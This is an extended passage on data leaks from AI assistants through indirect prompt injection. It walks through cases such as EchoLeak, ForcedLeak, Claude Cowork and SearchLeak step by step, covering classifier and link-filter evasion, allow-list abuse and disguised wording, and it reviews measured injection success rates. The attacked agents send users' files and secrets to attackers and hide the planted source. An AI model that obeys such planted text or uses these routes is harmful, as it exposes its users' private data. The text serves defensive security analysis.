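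Writer, a writing assistant for companies, allowed images from any address under `cloudfront.net`. This domain belongs to Amazon's content network, which delivers files for anyone who opens an account. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes a test in which a user uploaded a file of invented salaries and social security numbers, then added a web page as a source. Hidden text on the page got the model to send the file's contents to a CloudFront address whose logs the testers could read. Writer first replied that this wasn't a security issue, because real customers' accounts couldn't reach websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, and published its findings. Four days later, PromptArmor learned that Writer no longer displayed images or clickable links. This change blocks leaks through both without anyone having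 to judge which domains are safe, but users lose those features.

Superhuman, an e-mail program with an AI assistant, permitted requests to `docs.google.com`. Google Forms runs on the same host and accepts answers submitted as part of a web address. A request for a picture, which browsers and security tools generally treat as reading data, could therefore also store data in an attacker's form. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which the user only asked for a summary of recent mail and never opened the message with the planted text. One reply from the assistant sent out parts of more than 40 e-mails.

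PromptArmor reported this on a Friday night. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and deployed its first patch a day later. The testers also found two routes that didn't need Google Forms, so removing that host from the allow-list would have left both open. A related product, Superhuman Go, loaded images from the attacker's server, and the mail assistant's web search could open any address.

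PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* (April 2026) describes another attack that used Google Forms. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. PromptArmor doesn't say whether Codex had an allow-list for images, so the case may show only that attackers keep using Google Forms because it is convenient. Google's coding tool Antigravity is a clearer example. In November 2025, Willison noted that its browser tool's default allow-list included `webhook.site`, a service built to record incoming requests for whoever set up the address.

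People other than a domain's owner may therefore be able to read data sent there. Google owned the domains in the Bard and Superhuman cases, but it rents out or gives away space on them. The strict policy for the ticket dashboard avoids this problem because it permits no outside servers and allows only pictures embedded in the page. If Ana's company wants to load product photographs from a server, it needs a host that serves only the company's files and whose logs outsiders can't see.

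### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak combined several failures, and the permitted destination was the last of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an e-mail. The original disclosure is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, who worked at Aim Labs, the research group of a security firm. Aim's attack had to get past these obstacles:

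1. **Retrieval.** Copilot reads only the material that seems relevant to a question, so an e-mail on one subject would rarely come up. Aim sent one long e-mail with many sections, each headed as guidance on a different staff matter. Copilot splits long texts into pieces, and some piece was likely to match an ordinary question.
2. **The injection classifier.** Microsoft had a filter to catch instructions aimed at the model. Aim's e-mail never mentioned an AI and read like a request to the person who received it, so the filter passed it.
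3. **The link filter.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual Markdown form. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and Copilot left these links alone. At this point the attack could already succeed if the employee clicked.
4. **The click.** The same gap in the filter applied to images, and a browser fetches an image without a click.
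5. **The CSP.** The browser refused to fetch an image from Aim's server, so Aim went through the permitted domains. It found a Teams service that, when given an outside address, fetched the contents itself. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

The planted text also told the reader not to mention the e-mail, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

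When the browser requested an image from the Teams service, the service made a second request from Microsoft's side, where the browser's policy doesn't apply. People sometimes call this a redirect, but a redirect wouldn't have worked, because the browser would have made the second request itself and checked the new address against the policy. Aim had earlier found a SharePoint service that did the same as the Teams service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

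The image policy that Ravia prints has 29 different entries, 11 of which are wildcards covering every subdomain. The wildcard for Teams allowed the service that did the forwarding. Whoever added it probably wanted Teams to be able to supply pictures. To see that it was unsafe, they would have had to know what every server under the Teams domain did, and keep checking as other groups at Microsoft added more.

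Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Ravia doesn't say which of the five steps Microsoft repaired. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions that Copilot had recently begun to strip images and label-style links from content that came from outside. This would help against step 3, but not necessarily against another route to the same Teams service.

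Reddy and Gujral also rate eight kinds of defence against each step. They expect a strict CSP to stop the leak, and advise vendors to permit only the first-party origins an application needs. That advice could easily have failed here, because Teams was a first-party origin for Microsoft. Their suggestion of a signed media proxy seems better. The host application signs each image address it approves, and the proxy fetches only addresses with a valid signature, so it would refuse an address the model made up. The ratings are predictions, since Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts and ran no experiments, although one sentence about their table refers to "our tests".

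### An expired domain

The ForcedLeak case began with an enquiry sent through a web form, much like the outsider's ticket in Ana's system. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, lets companies collect enquiries from the public through such forms. An attacker could put instructions in an enquiry, and Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, would read them when an employee later asked about the enquiry. The agent then placed customers' e-mail addresses in the URL of an image.

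Salesforce's policy limited where images could come from, but its list of allowed domains still included one whose registration had lapsed. Researchers from the security firm Noma bought it for five dollars, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Unlike the Google and Teams domains, this one may have been safe when it was added to the list and become unsafe only when its owner changed.

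Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and by 8 September had added a second check that stops its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The second check is useful because it acts on what the agent writes before that output reaches a browser. But it also relies on a list of trusted addresses, so it could fail in the same way if nobody maintains the list. A company that permits outside domains should record each one's owner and expiry date, and remove those it no longer uses.

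### Claude Cowork and Anthropic's own API

In the Cowork case, the permitted server belonged to the assistant's maker, and no browser was involved. Claude can write and run code in an isolated environment that can reach only a short list of domains. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, where programs send requests to Claude. That address also accepts file uploads, and the key sent with a request determines which customer's account receives the file.

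Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the consequence in October 2025. A document with planted instructions gave Claude the attacker's key, and Claude saved the user's last conversation as a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes per file this way, far more than fits in an image's address. Rehberger reported it to Anthropic, which closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic reversed its decision and said such leaks were in scope. Rehberger had already proposed fixing the problem by letting the environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

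Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, in January 2026 with the same vulnerability. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed Cowork uploading a confidential loan estimate to an attacker's account without the user's approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records through the same route. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine that isolates the code Cowork runs.

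In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic later explained its mistake. It had thought of the allow-list as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function reachable through it. Cowork needed the API to get answers from Claude, but the API's entry on the list also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. The proxy that enforced the list checked only the destination, so it couldn't distinguish between the two uses.

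This lesson also explains the browser cases. Superhuman's entry for Google Docs also allowed form submissions, and Microsoft's entry for Teams pictures also allowed a fetching service. A designer can apply the lesson by listing everything each permitted server does with a request and checking whether a stranger could receive the result. Nobody outside Google could complete that list for a domain as large as `google.com`.

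The repair adds a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes on only those that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use a key planted by an attacker. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, as Teams did when it forwarded the data in EchoLeak. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, and only the machine has a record of which token it was given.

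Tying requests to the session limits uploads to the user's own account, but data could still leak, depending on what the account can do with an uploaded file. If the API had a function that published a file at a public address, an attacker might be able to get the data without an account of his own.

The proxy protects Cowork, but other products need their own fixes. Claude's ordinary chat, for example, runs code in different containers on Anthropic's servers. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes a chain of flaws in chat that again let data leak through the file-upload function, in a default session with no connectors. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reported that Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw at the start of the chain but was still working on the rest.

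A CSP can't make this distinction for a generated page. It checks where a script sends a request, but the script can attach any key to that request. If the dashboard is allowed to contact a service where strangers can hold accounts, it may be able to send the tickets to a stranger's account. This is another reason to have the host application fetch data for the page.

### Leaking through the choice of a link

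A model limited to a list of exact addresses can still leak data if an attacker sees which address it picks. Claude's tool for reading web pages had a stricter rule than any of the allow-lists above. Willison (2025) reported in *Claude API* that Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. This rule blocks the usual method, in which the model adds private data to the end of an attacker's address.

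But the rule also allowed the tool to follow links on pages it had already fetched. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul, a security researcher, exploited this with a fake coffee-shop site. According to the site, an AI visitor had to find its user's profile in an alphabetical directory. Each page had a link for every letter, which led to another page of letters. Claude followed the links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which it remembered from earlier chats. It did not break the rule, because it never composed an address, but Paul's server recorded the path it took.

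The amount of data is easy to calculate. A choice among *n* equally likely links carries log₂ *n* bits, and *k* choices in a row carry *k* times as much. For 26 links,

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

or exactly one letter. If the name, city and employer come to 35 letters, Claude has to follow 35 links, which carry about 165 bits. That is slow for stealing documents but enough to identify a person.

Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links it finds on fetched pages. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the flaw internally. In principle, Claude's choice among search results still carries information, but an attacker would need several of his own pages among the results, and he could not lead Claude on to a second page of letters. *The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, makes the broader point that Claude could leak data even though it could only read from the site, because the path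 of a read request carries information outward.

So a generated page can leak data through a fixed set of links, even if nobody can add data to them. Suppose Ana's dashboard could load any of 40 small pictures from an attacker's server, one for each letter, digit and common punctuation mark. A script could spell out the customer list by requesting pictures in order. Two hundred records of 60 characters each would take 12,000 requests, or 20 minutes at ten a second, and Ana may well leave the dashboard open longer than that.

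Ordinary links leak much less. If a script moves the frame to one of 26 addresses, the dashboard disappears and the attacker gets one letter each time Ana opens it. If the page has no scripts, he gets a letter only when she clicks. Two letters are still enough to single out one customer among two hundred. A page with one outside link can leak one bit through whether the request arrives, and somewhat more through when it arrives.

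Reducing the number of links therefore helps only a little. Who can see the requests matters more. If all the links lead to the company's own help pages, an outsider learns nothing from the choice among them. It is safest to fix the links before the model reads any tickets, as in the design where the model writes the page first, and to show web addresses in tickets as plain text. Otherwise a customer can supply a destination by including his own website in a complaint.

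If a permitted host shows download counts for each file, an attacker who has published files there could also use the counts to tell which ones a page downloaded. A designer should check whether the public script libraries that some products permit show such counts, even though the attacker can't see those hosts' logs.

### How much the case reports prove

These cases are all demonstrations by researchers, often on test accounts with invented data. They prove that a leak was possible in a particular version of a product, but provide very little evidence of how often an attack would work. A published demonstration normally shows the version that finally worked. The Bard document took Rehberger ten attempts to write. His upload attack on Claude worked on the first try, then failed for a long time until he hid the important step among harmless code.

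The reports also don't show what share of products have this fault, because researchers and security firms publish when they break something, and nobody knows how many allow-lists they tried without success. Pluto's test of artifacts is a rare published case in which the network rules stopped every probe, five in all. Aim and PromptArmor also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to choose striking cases, but the vendors' repairs confirm that the flaws were real.

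Severity scores don't fill the gap, because they rate how bad a flaw could be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, although both described a network attack that needed no action from the user.

There seems to be no confirmed case of criminals using any of these leaks, and vendors repaired most of the flaws before or soon after publication. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. But a theft of this kind would be hard to notice. Anthropic points out that after a planted instruction has steered an agent, the log records only a successful, authorised call. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found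 no trace of it in its own browser or network records.

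## Leaks through faulty renderers and broken frames

In EchoLeak and the similar cases, browsers enforced the vendors' rules, but those rules permitted the leaks. Containment can also fail when a page gets past its frame, a filter runs too late, or somebody opens the content in a program with weaker rules. Researchers reported four such failures in 2026, two in ChatGPT and two in Microsoft's Copilot products.

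### Messages accepted from any frame

ChatGPT can turn HTML in a conversation into a working page, which OpenAI calls a preview. The preview runs in a restricted frame at a different web address, so its scripts can't read the ChatGPT page around it. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), a report for the security firm Parameter, found that this isolation held, but Goyal still reached the user's account through a part of the ChatGPT page unrelated to previews.

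That part was MathLive, a library for mathematical notation, which ChatGPT loaded into its own page when a conversation contained an interactive graph. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard, and other windows could send it messages to change the layout of the keys. The attack had four steps:

1. The preview sent a new keyboard layout that contained HTML. MathLive accepted it without checking which page had sent it.
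2. MathLive inserted the HTML into the ChatGPT page. One of its functions looked as if it might clean the HTML, but it only marked it as trusted.
3. Browsers don't run script tags inserted in this way, so the HTML contained a new iframe instead. Because the ChatGPT page had created this frame and put no sandbox on it, the frame had ChatGPT's own origin.
4. ChatGPT's CSP still applied in the new frame and blocked scripts written in the page. But it allowed scripts from YouTube, and one YouTube service returned a script that included text from the request. The attacker's code could therefore arrive as a permitted script.

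The code could then do whatever ChatGPT's own page could do for the signed-in user. In Goyal's tests, it listed the user's conversations, opened one that the user had never shared, and sent part of it to an outside server. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the code read the session token, which identifies the logged-in user to the server.

The first working version posed little threat because the victim had to connect an app that the researchers controlled. They next tried an HTML attachment, but the graph, the only part listening for the messages, disappeared when they shared the conversation publicly. In the final version, an ordinary shared conversation contained both a graph and a page written by the model, and the victim only had to open the link while signed in. Goyal reproduced this three times in a separate account.

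An outsider could have put the link in a ticket, so Ana's private chats could have leaked this way even if she had never connected her ticket system. The attack would presumably also have worked in her own conversation if a planted instruction had led the model to write the same page there and the conversation also contained a graph.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), OpenAI raised the flaw's priority from P2 to P1 three days later, and ChatGPT's web versions have blocked the attack since 26 October. On 31 October MathLive released a version that accepts messages only from its own origin unless a developer allows others. Parameter found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*,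 called "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

MathLive wrongly assumed that only the host's own code would send messages to the keyboard, and its repair corrects this. OpenAI's developers may not have known that the keyboard's message listener existed. Even if a designer keeps the official message bridge narrow, any library they load into the host page can open another one. The designer would have to check every listener in the page after each library update, or put such libraries in a frame with a separate origin, where inserted HTML can't reach the login.

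The YouTube entry resembles the permitted destinations through which data leaked, except that the permitted server supplied code. The risk also depends on which page has the permission. Allowing hosts of public code libraries adds little risk to Claude's artifacts, but on the main ChatGPT page the rule about scripts was the last barrier between the inserted HTML and the user's account.

### Windows opened outside the sandbox

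In September 2026 OpenAI had repaired another fault in the same preview, which Alexey Bukhteyev of the security firm Check Point had found. The fault bypassed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off or limits live browsing, agent mode and other features that a planted instruction could use to send data out. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* describes an attack in which the user only had to chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share.

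The preview's sandbox allowed pop-ups and let them escape the sandbox. OpenAI tried to control them by changing the function that opens windows inside the preview. But TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that a page could create another frame within itself, which had an unmodified copy of the function. A window opened from that frame escaped the restrictions of both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode. It could send the conversation to the attacker, show a fake login page or offer malware disguised as an update.

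TechRadar reported in its headline that the researchers gained access to the "entire chat history". Check Point's research director, Eli Smadja, told Clubic only that attackers could steal conversation data. His narrower claim fits the mechanism better, since escaping the sandbox doesn't by itself give a window ChatGPT's origin.

The mistake was to rely on a restriction that ran inside the hostile page, where the attacker's code could get around it. The link warning in Datasette Apps has the same weakness. OpenAI fixed the preview by removing both sandbox permissions, a restriction the browser enforces on every frame within the preview, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked.

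The fault was worse in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application. Browsers normally require a click before a page can open a window, but the browser built into this application didn't, so a page could leak the conversation without any sign on the screen. A tester who tried the preview only in an ordinary browser would have missed this.

### An image fetched before the answer was cleaned

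SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which answers employees' questions from their mail, calendars and files. In a disclosure republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Varonis, the security firm that found SearchLeak, describes three weaknesses.

The first concerned the address of the search page, which could include a question. Copilot treated this text as a prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in a link that the employee had to click only once. The Next Web points out that the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag it. The attacker also didn't have to plant anything in the employee's mail or files, so a filter that examined only retrieved material would have missed the instructions.

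Copilot's answer included an image whose address contained private data. The second weakness was that the browser requested this image before Microsoft's software had finished removing such image tags from the answer. The third, according to ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, was that the request went to Bing's image service, which then contacted the attacker's server itself. The page's CSP couldn't stop Bing's request, just as it couldn't stop the one from Teams in EchoLeak. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak a year earlier, but another of its services could still forward data in much the same way.

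The employee would have seen only that Copilot was thinking. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), the attack could reach e-mails, meeting details, stored files and two-factor codes, which people enter along with a password. A code is valuable to an attacker who already has the password, and it is short enough to fit easily in an image's address.

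Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June, and that customers didn't have to install anything. WinBuzzer found no public evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaw at the time. Microsoft rated it critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5 (The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026)). For EchoLeak, Microsoft's score had been higher than the database's.

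Cleaning an answer after displaying it can be too late, because a browser can request an image as soon as it processes the tag, and deleting the tag can't recall data already sent. This is an easy mistake in a chat product, because users like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, while a filter works most easily on finished text. The host can keep the gradual display if it holds back each tag until the tag is complete and checks it before adding it to the page. The host can also clean the answer first in an inert document, where the browser parses HTML without loading images.

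Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, reported that ChatGPT had begun checking with its server whether an image was safe before rendering it. He found it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from outside domains, but ChatGPT at least ran the check before requesting the image.

Cleaning works for a chat answer or the text of a ticket, because neither needs scripts. It can't make Ana's dashboard safe, because a script in the page can create a new image after the filter has finished.

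### Mail that an agent sends to its own user

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's mail and files, could e-mail its own user without asking for approval. As Willison described in May 2026, these messages could contain images hosted on outside servers, which the mail view loaded when the user opened the message. Planted instructions could therefore lead the agent to put private data in an image's address. Opening the message would then send the data to the outside server, even though only the user had received the message.

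The attacker could get whole files this way. OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, can create download links that work without a login. An image's address can hold only a little data, but one of these links fits, and the attacker can then use it to download the file directly from OneDrive. Like the session token in the ChatGPT case, the link gives access to far more data than it contains.

A simple version of the audience rule would have allowed the message, because only Ana can read her inbox and she may read everything that her agent has read. But that version covers only who can open the message, not which servers the mail program contacts when she does. To apply the rule correctly, the host would have to treat an inbox that loads outside images as a public destination, unless it can guarantee that the message contains no such images.

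Willison doesn't mention a fix. Microsoft could require approval for each message, but Ana probably wouldn't notice a long image address in a dialog box. Sending the agent's messages as plain text would stop the automatic leak without her having to decide anything. A link in the text could still carry data if she clicked it.

### Which protections would have worked

The table covers three common protections. For Copilot Cowork, "narrow message bridge" means a mail tool that accepts only plain text, because the agent used a tool rather than a page's message bridge.

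| Fault | Separate origin | Narrow message bridge | Cleaning before display |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT preview, messages | Already in place, but not enough | Yes | Yes, if it removed the new frame |
| ChatGPT preview, pop-ups | No | No | No |
| SearchLeak | No | No | Yes |
| Copilot Cowork mail | No | Yes, for the automatic leak | Yes, for the automatic leak |

Giving the generated content a separate origin wouldn't have prevented any of the four leaks by itself, but it made the first ChatGPT attack much harder. If the preview had shared ChatGPT's origin, its script could have read the account directly, and Goyal wouldn't have needed MathLive or YouTube. A separate origin protects data outside the page, but in the other three cases the attacker could put the data into the content itself.

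None of the three protections deals with the pop-ups, which required a tighter sandbox. A stricter CSP could also have stopped SearchLeak by blocking images from Bing. It wouldn't have helped in the Copilot Cowork case unless the mail view had also enforced it. An assistant's maker can't count on that when users read their mail in other companies' programs.

### Containment that follows the content

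Ana may well open her dashboard outside the assistant. Some of the rules that contain it stay with the page, but others apply only in the window where she first saw it.

| Where she opens it | What still restricts it | What the host can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| In its own browser tab | The policy that the server sends with the page | Include the sandbox in that policy |
| As a saved HTML file | Only a policy written into the file | Add the policy before saving, or remove the scripts |
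| In an e-mail | The mail program's rules, which may allow outside images | Send plain text |
| As a spreadsheet | The spreadsheet program's rules | Write every value as text, so that none can act as a formula |
| As a PDF made on a server | The rules of the browser that makes the PDF | Apply the same policy and block network access |

The saved file is probably the most common of these. A `<meta>` policy stays in the file and can still block image requests, but a script could send out the customers' addresses by navigating to a URL that contains them. For most purposes Ana needs only a record of what the dashboard showed, so the host could save a version without scripts, outside images or hidden columns.

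Spreadsheets and PDFs can also cause web requests. Some spreadsheet programs have formulas that contact a web address, and a customer could type such a formula into a ticket. A server that makes PDFs often opens the page in a browser first. If the page's scripts run there, they may reach machines inside the company's network, as scripts could from the frame in Notebook Intelligence.

Exporting can also remove the labels that information-flow control depends on. If the host application keeps those labels in its own records, the saved file no longer shows that it draws on Ana's mail and an outsider's ticket. When she later gives the file to another assistant, that assistant may treat it as her own trusted work. The host could write the labels into the file, but they would help only if the next program read them and could tell whether anyone had changed them.

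A vendor that finds a fault in one viewer may have to disable it temporarily. BeyondMachines described a flaw in how shared ChatGPT conversations handled SVG, a picture format written as code. The flaw meant that a drawing could hide deceptive links. OpenAI reportedly disabled link sharing while a full fix was pending. A vendor can't disable copies that people have already downloaded or mailed, so it needs to restrict copies before people download or mail them.

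If Ana wants her dashboard by e-mail every Monday, the host can send her a short plain-text message with a link to the page. The host's own software should write the message and the link, so that neither contains anything the model chose. The dashboard then opens in its usual frame, under the current policy, instead of in the mail program.

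## Trials of models, filters and human reviewers

Faults in frames and renderers do less damage if the model never writes a harmful page. The model may ignore the planted text, a classifier may catch it, or a person may refuse to approve the result. Each of these defences depends on judging content correctly, so each sometimes fails, and researchers have tried to measure how often.

### How often an agent hid secrets in a page

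Pluto Security seems to have run the only published trial in which the harmful result was a generated page. The trial used the doctored integration guide, whose planted passage was worded like company policy and was not addressed to an AI. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent hid the synthetic secrets in the page and published it.

Ten successes in 85 attempts is a rate of 11.8%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.5% to 20% (the 95% interval). Pluto also says it ran the task 145 times, but doesn't explain how the 85 attempts relate to those runs. The other 60 may have been control runs with a clean guide. If all 145 were attacks and only these ten succeeded, the rate falls to 6.9%.

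Pluto doesn't name the models it tested, but it reports that more capable models followed Claude's content rules better, which suggests that it tested several. If so, 11.8% is an average, and it could combine a weak model that often complied with a strong one that almost never did. A company can't use that figure to predict what its own assistant will do.

Claude Code's instructions for publishing a page forbid impersonation, invented records presented as real, and forms that collect passwords under false pretences. These rules all protect the people who view a page, but none requires the model to keep the author's own secrets out of the page. Pluto suggests a rule that users can add, but doesn't report testing it.

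The user had also told the agent to follow the guide, which gave the guide more authority than a ticket that Ana's assistant only needs to count. Other results suggest that such authority matters a great deal. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic e-mailed an employee a ready-made prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, because as far as it could tell the request came from its user. Some artifacts offer viewers prompts to copy into Claude, and these carry the same risk.

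Vaughan (2026) summarises IssueTrojanBench, a benchmark that tests Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with malicious descriptions of software issues. Coding agents treat an issue description as a trusted account of the work they need to do. Across 4,176 runs, 66.5% of the attacks got past every safeguard. Ana's assistant is closer to the position of these agents when she asks it to resolve her tickets than when she asks for a chart of them, because making a chart gives it no reason to do what any ticket says.

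### Low rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic reports far lower rates on a standard benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, that measures how easily injected text can steer an agent. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the failures, the success rate was 5–6%.

An outsider can file more than one ticket, so the second figure is the more useful one for Ana's company. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

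1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.1% and *k* at 100, this gives 9.5%, the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's figure. Earlier models did much worse. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts and 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) lists 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best result for a model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

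A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If fifteen attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported 20.0%. Some targets seem to resist repeated attempts while others fail after only a few, so an attacker may do better by trying many companies once each than one company many times.

Anthropic's card also includes browser tests, in which the agent reads and operates web pages. These are the attack success rates with Anthropic's additional safeguards turned off:

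| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

The Decoder reports that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Without safeguards, the model failed about 4% of the time, so that result must depend on them. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse in the Gray Swan test, where attackers succeeded against it 5.9% of the time.

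Results can differ between settings by much more than this. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

None of these figures comes from a test in which a model wrote a web page. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI published them only for connectors, and Google published them for none of these uses. OpenAI's test is the closest to Ana's situation, but it used known attacks and produced a single score, with no figure for repeated attempts.

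### What zero successes in 720 attempts can rule out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. A successful injection would have caused serious harm in real use, such as data theft, fraud or phishing. The models tested were Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all in auto mode.

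Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*

If the 720 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the limit would rise to 4.1%. If 3% of all scenarios of this kind worked every time, a random set of 72 would miss them all about 11% of the time.

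So the test makes it unlikely that more than about one in 25 such attacks works reliably, but it can't rule out one in a hundred. Both limits assume that future attacks resemble these 72. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Opus 4.7, an older model, and an attacker who can practise on the current product isn't restricted to attacks that happen to carry over from an older model.

The test also shows very little about what automatic mode adds, because the models stopped nearly every attack without the filter, leaving almost none for it to block. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on the same three models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 runs if each model had 720.

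The difference was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of that review the week before the post appeared, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

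Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the filter more directly. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got through. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The 7% is more relevant for that same reason when judging a defence against a determined outsider.

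### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attacks designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), adapting their attacks to each defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

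Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, show that an attacker may only need to change the wording of an attack. Their agent held a synthetic secret, read a web page that the attacker controlled, and then took one action. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page and did not leak it after reading a clean one. GPT-4o resisted ten openly worded kinds of attack in all 200 runs. When the researchers presented the same leak as a routine technical step or a message to a trusted server, it succeeded in 40.0% of runs, and two of the wordings worked every time. Five of the six models they tested showed a large gap between open and disguised wording.

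Small changes in wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. Five paraphrases of one successful attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. But an attacker still needs a good starting point. When Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen new pages around new pretexts, the attack failed in all 130 runs.

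They also varied the instruction to keep the secret confidential. Removing it raised the success rate from 31.9% to 38.1%, an increase no larger than the difference between two identical runs. A broader instruction that prohibited sending the secret "in any form" reduced the rate to zero in 120 runs. With a list of prohibited actions that lacked that phrase, the rate was 48.8%. These differences are a good reason to test a rule like the one Pluto suggests before relying on it.

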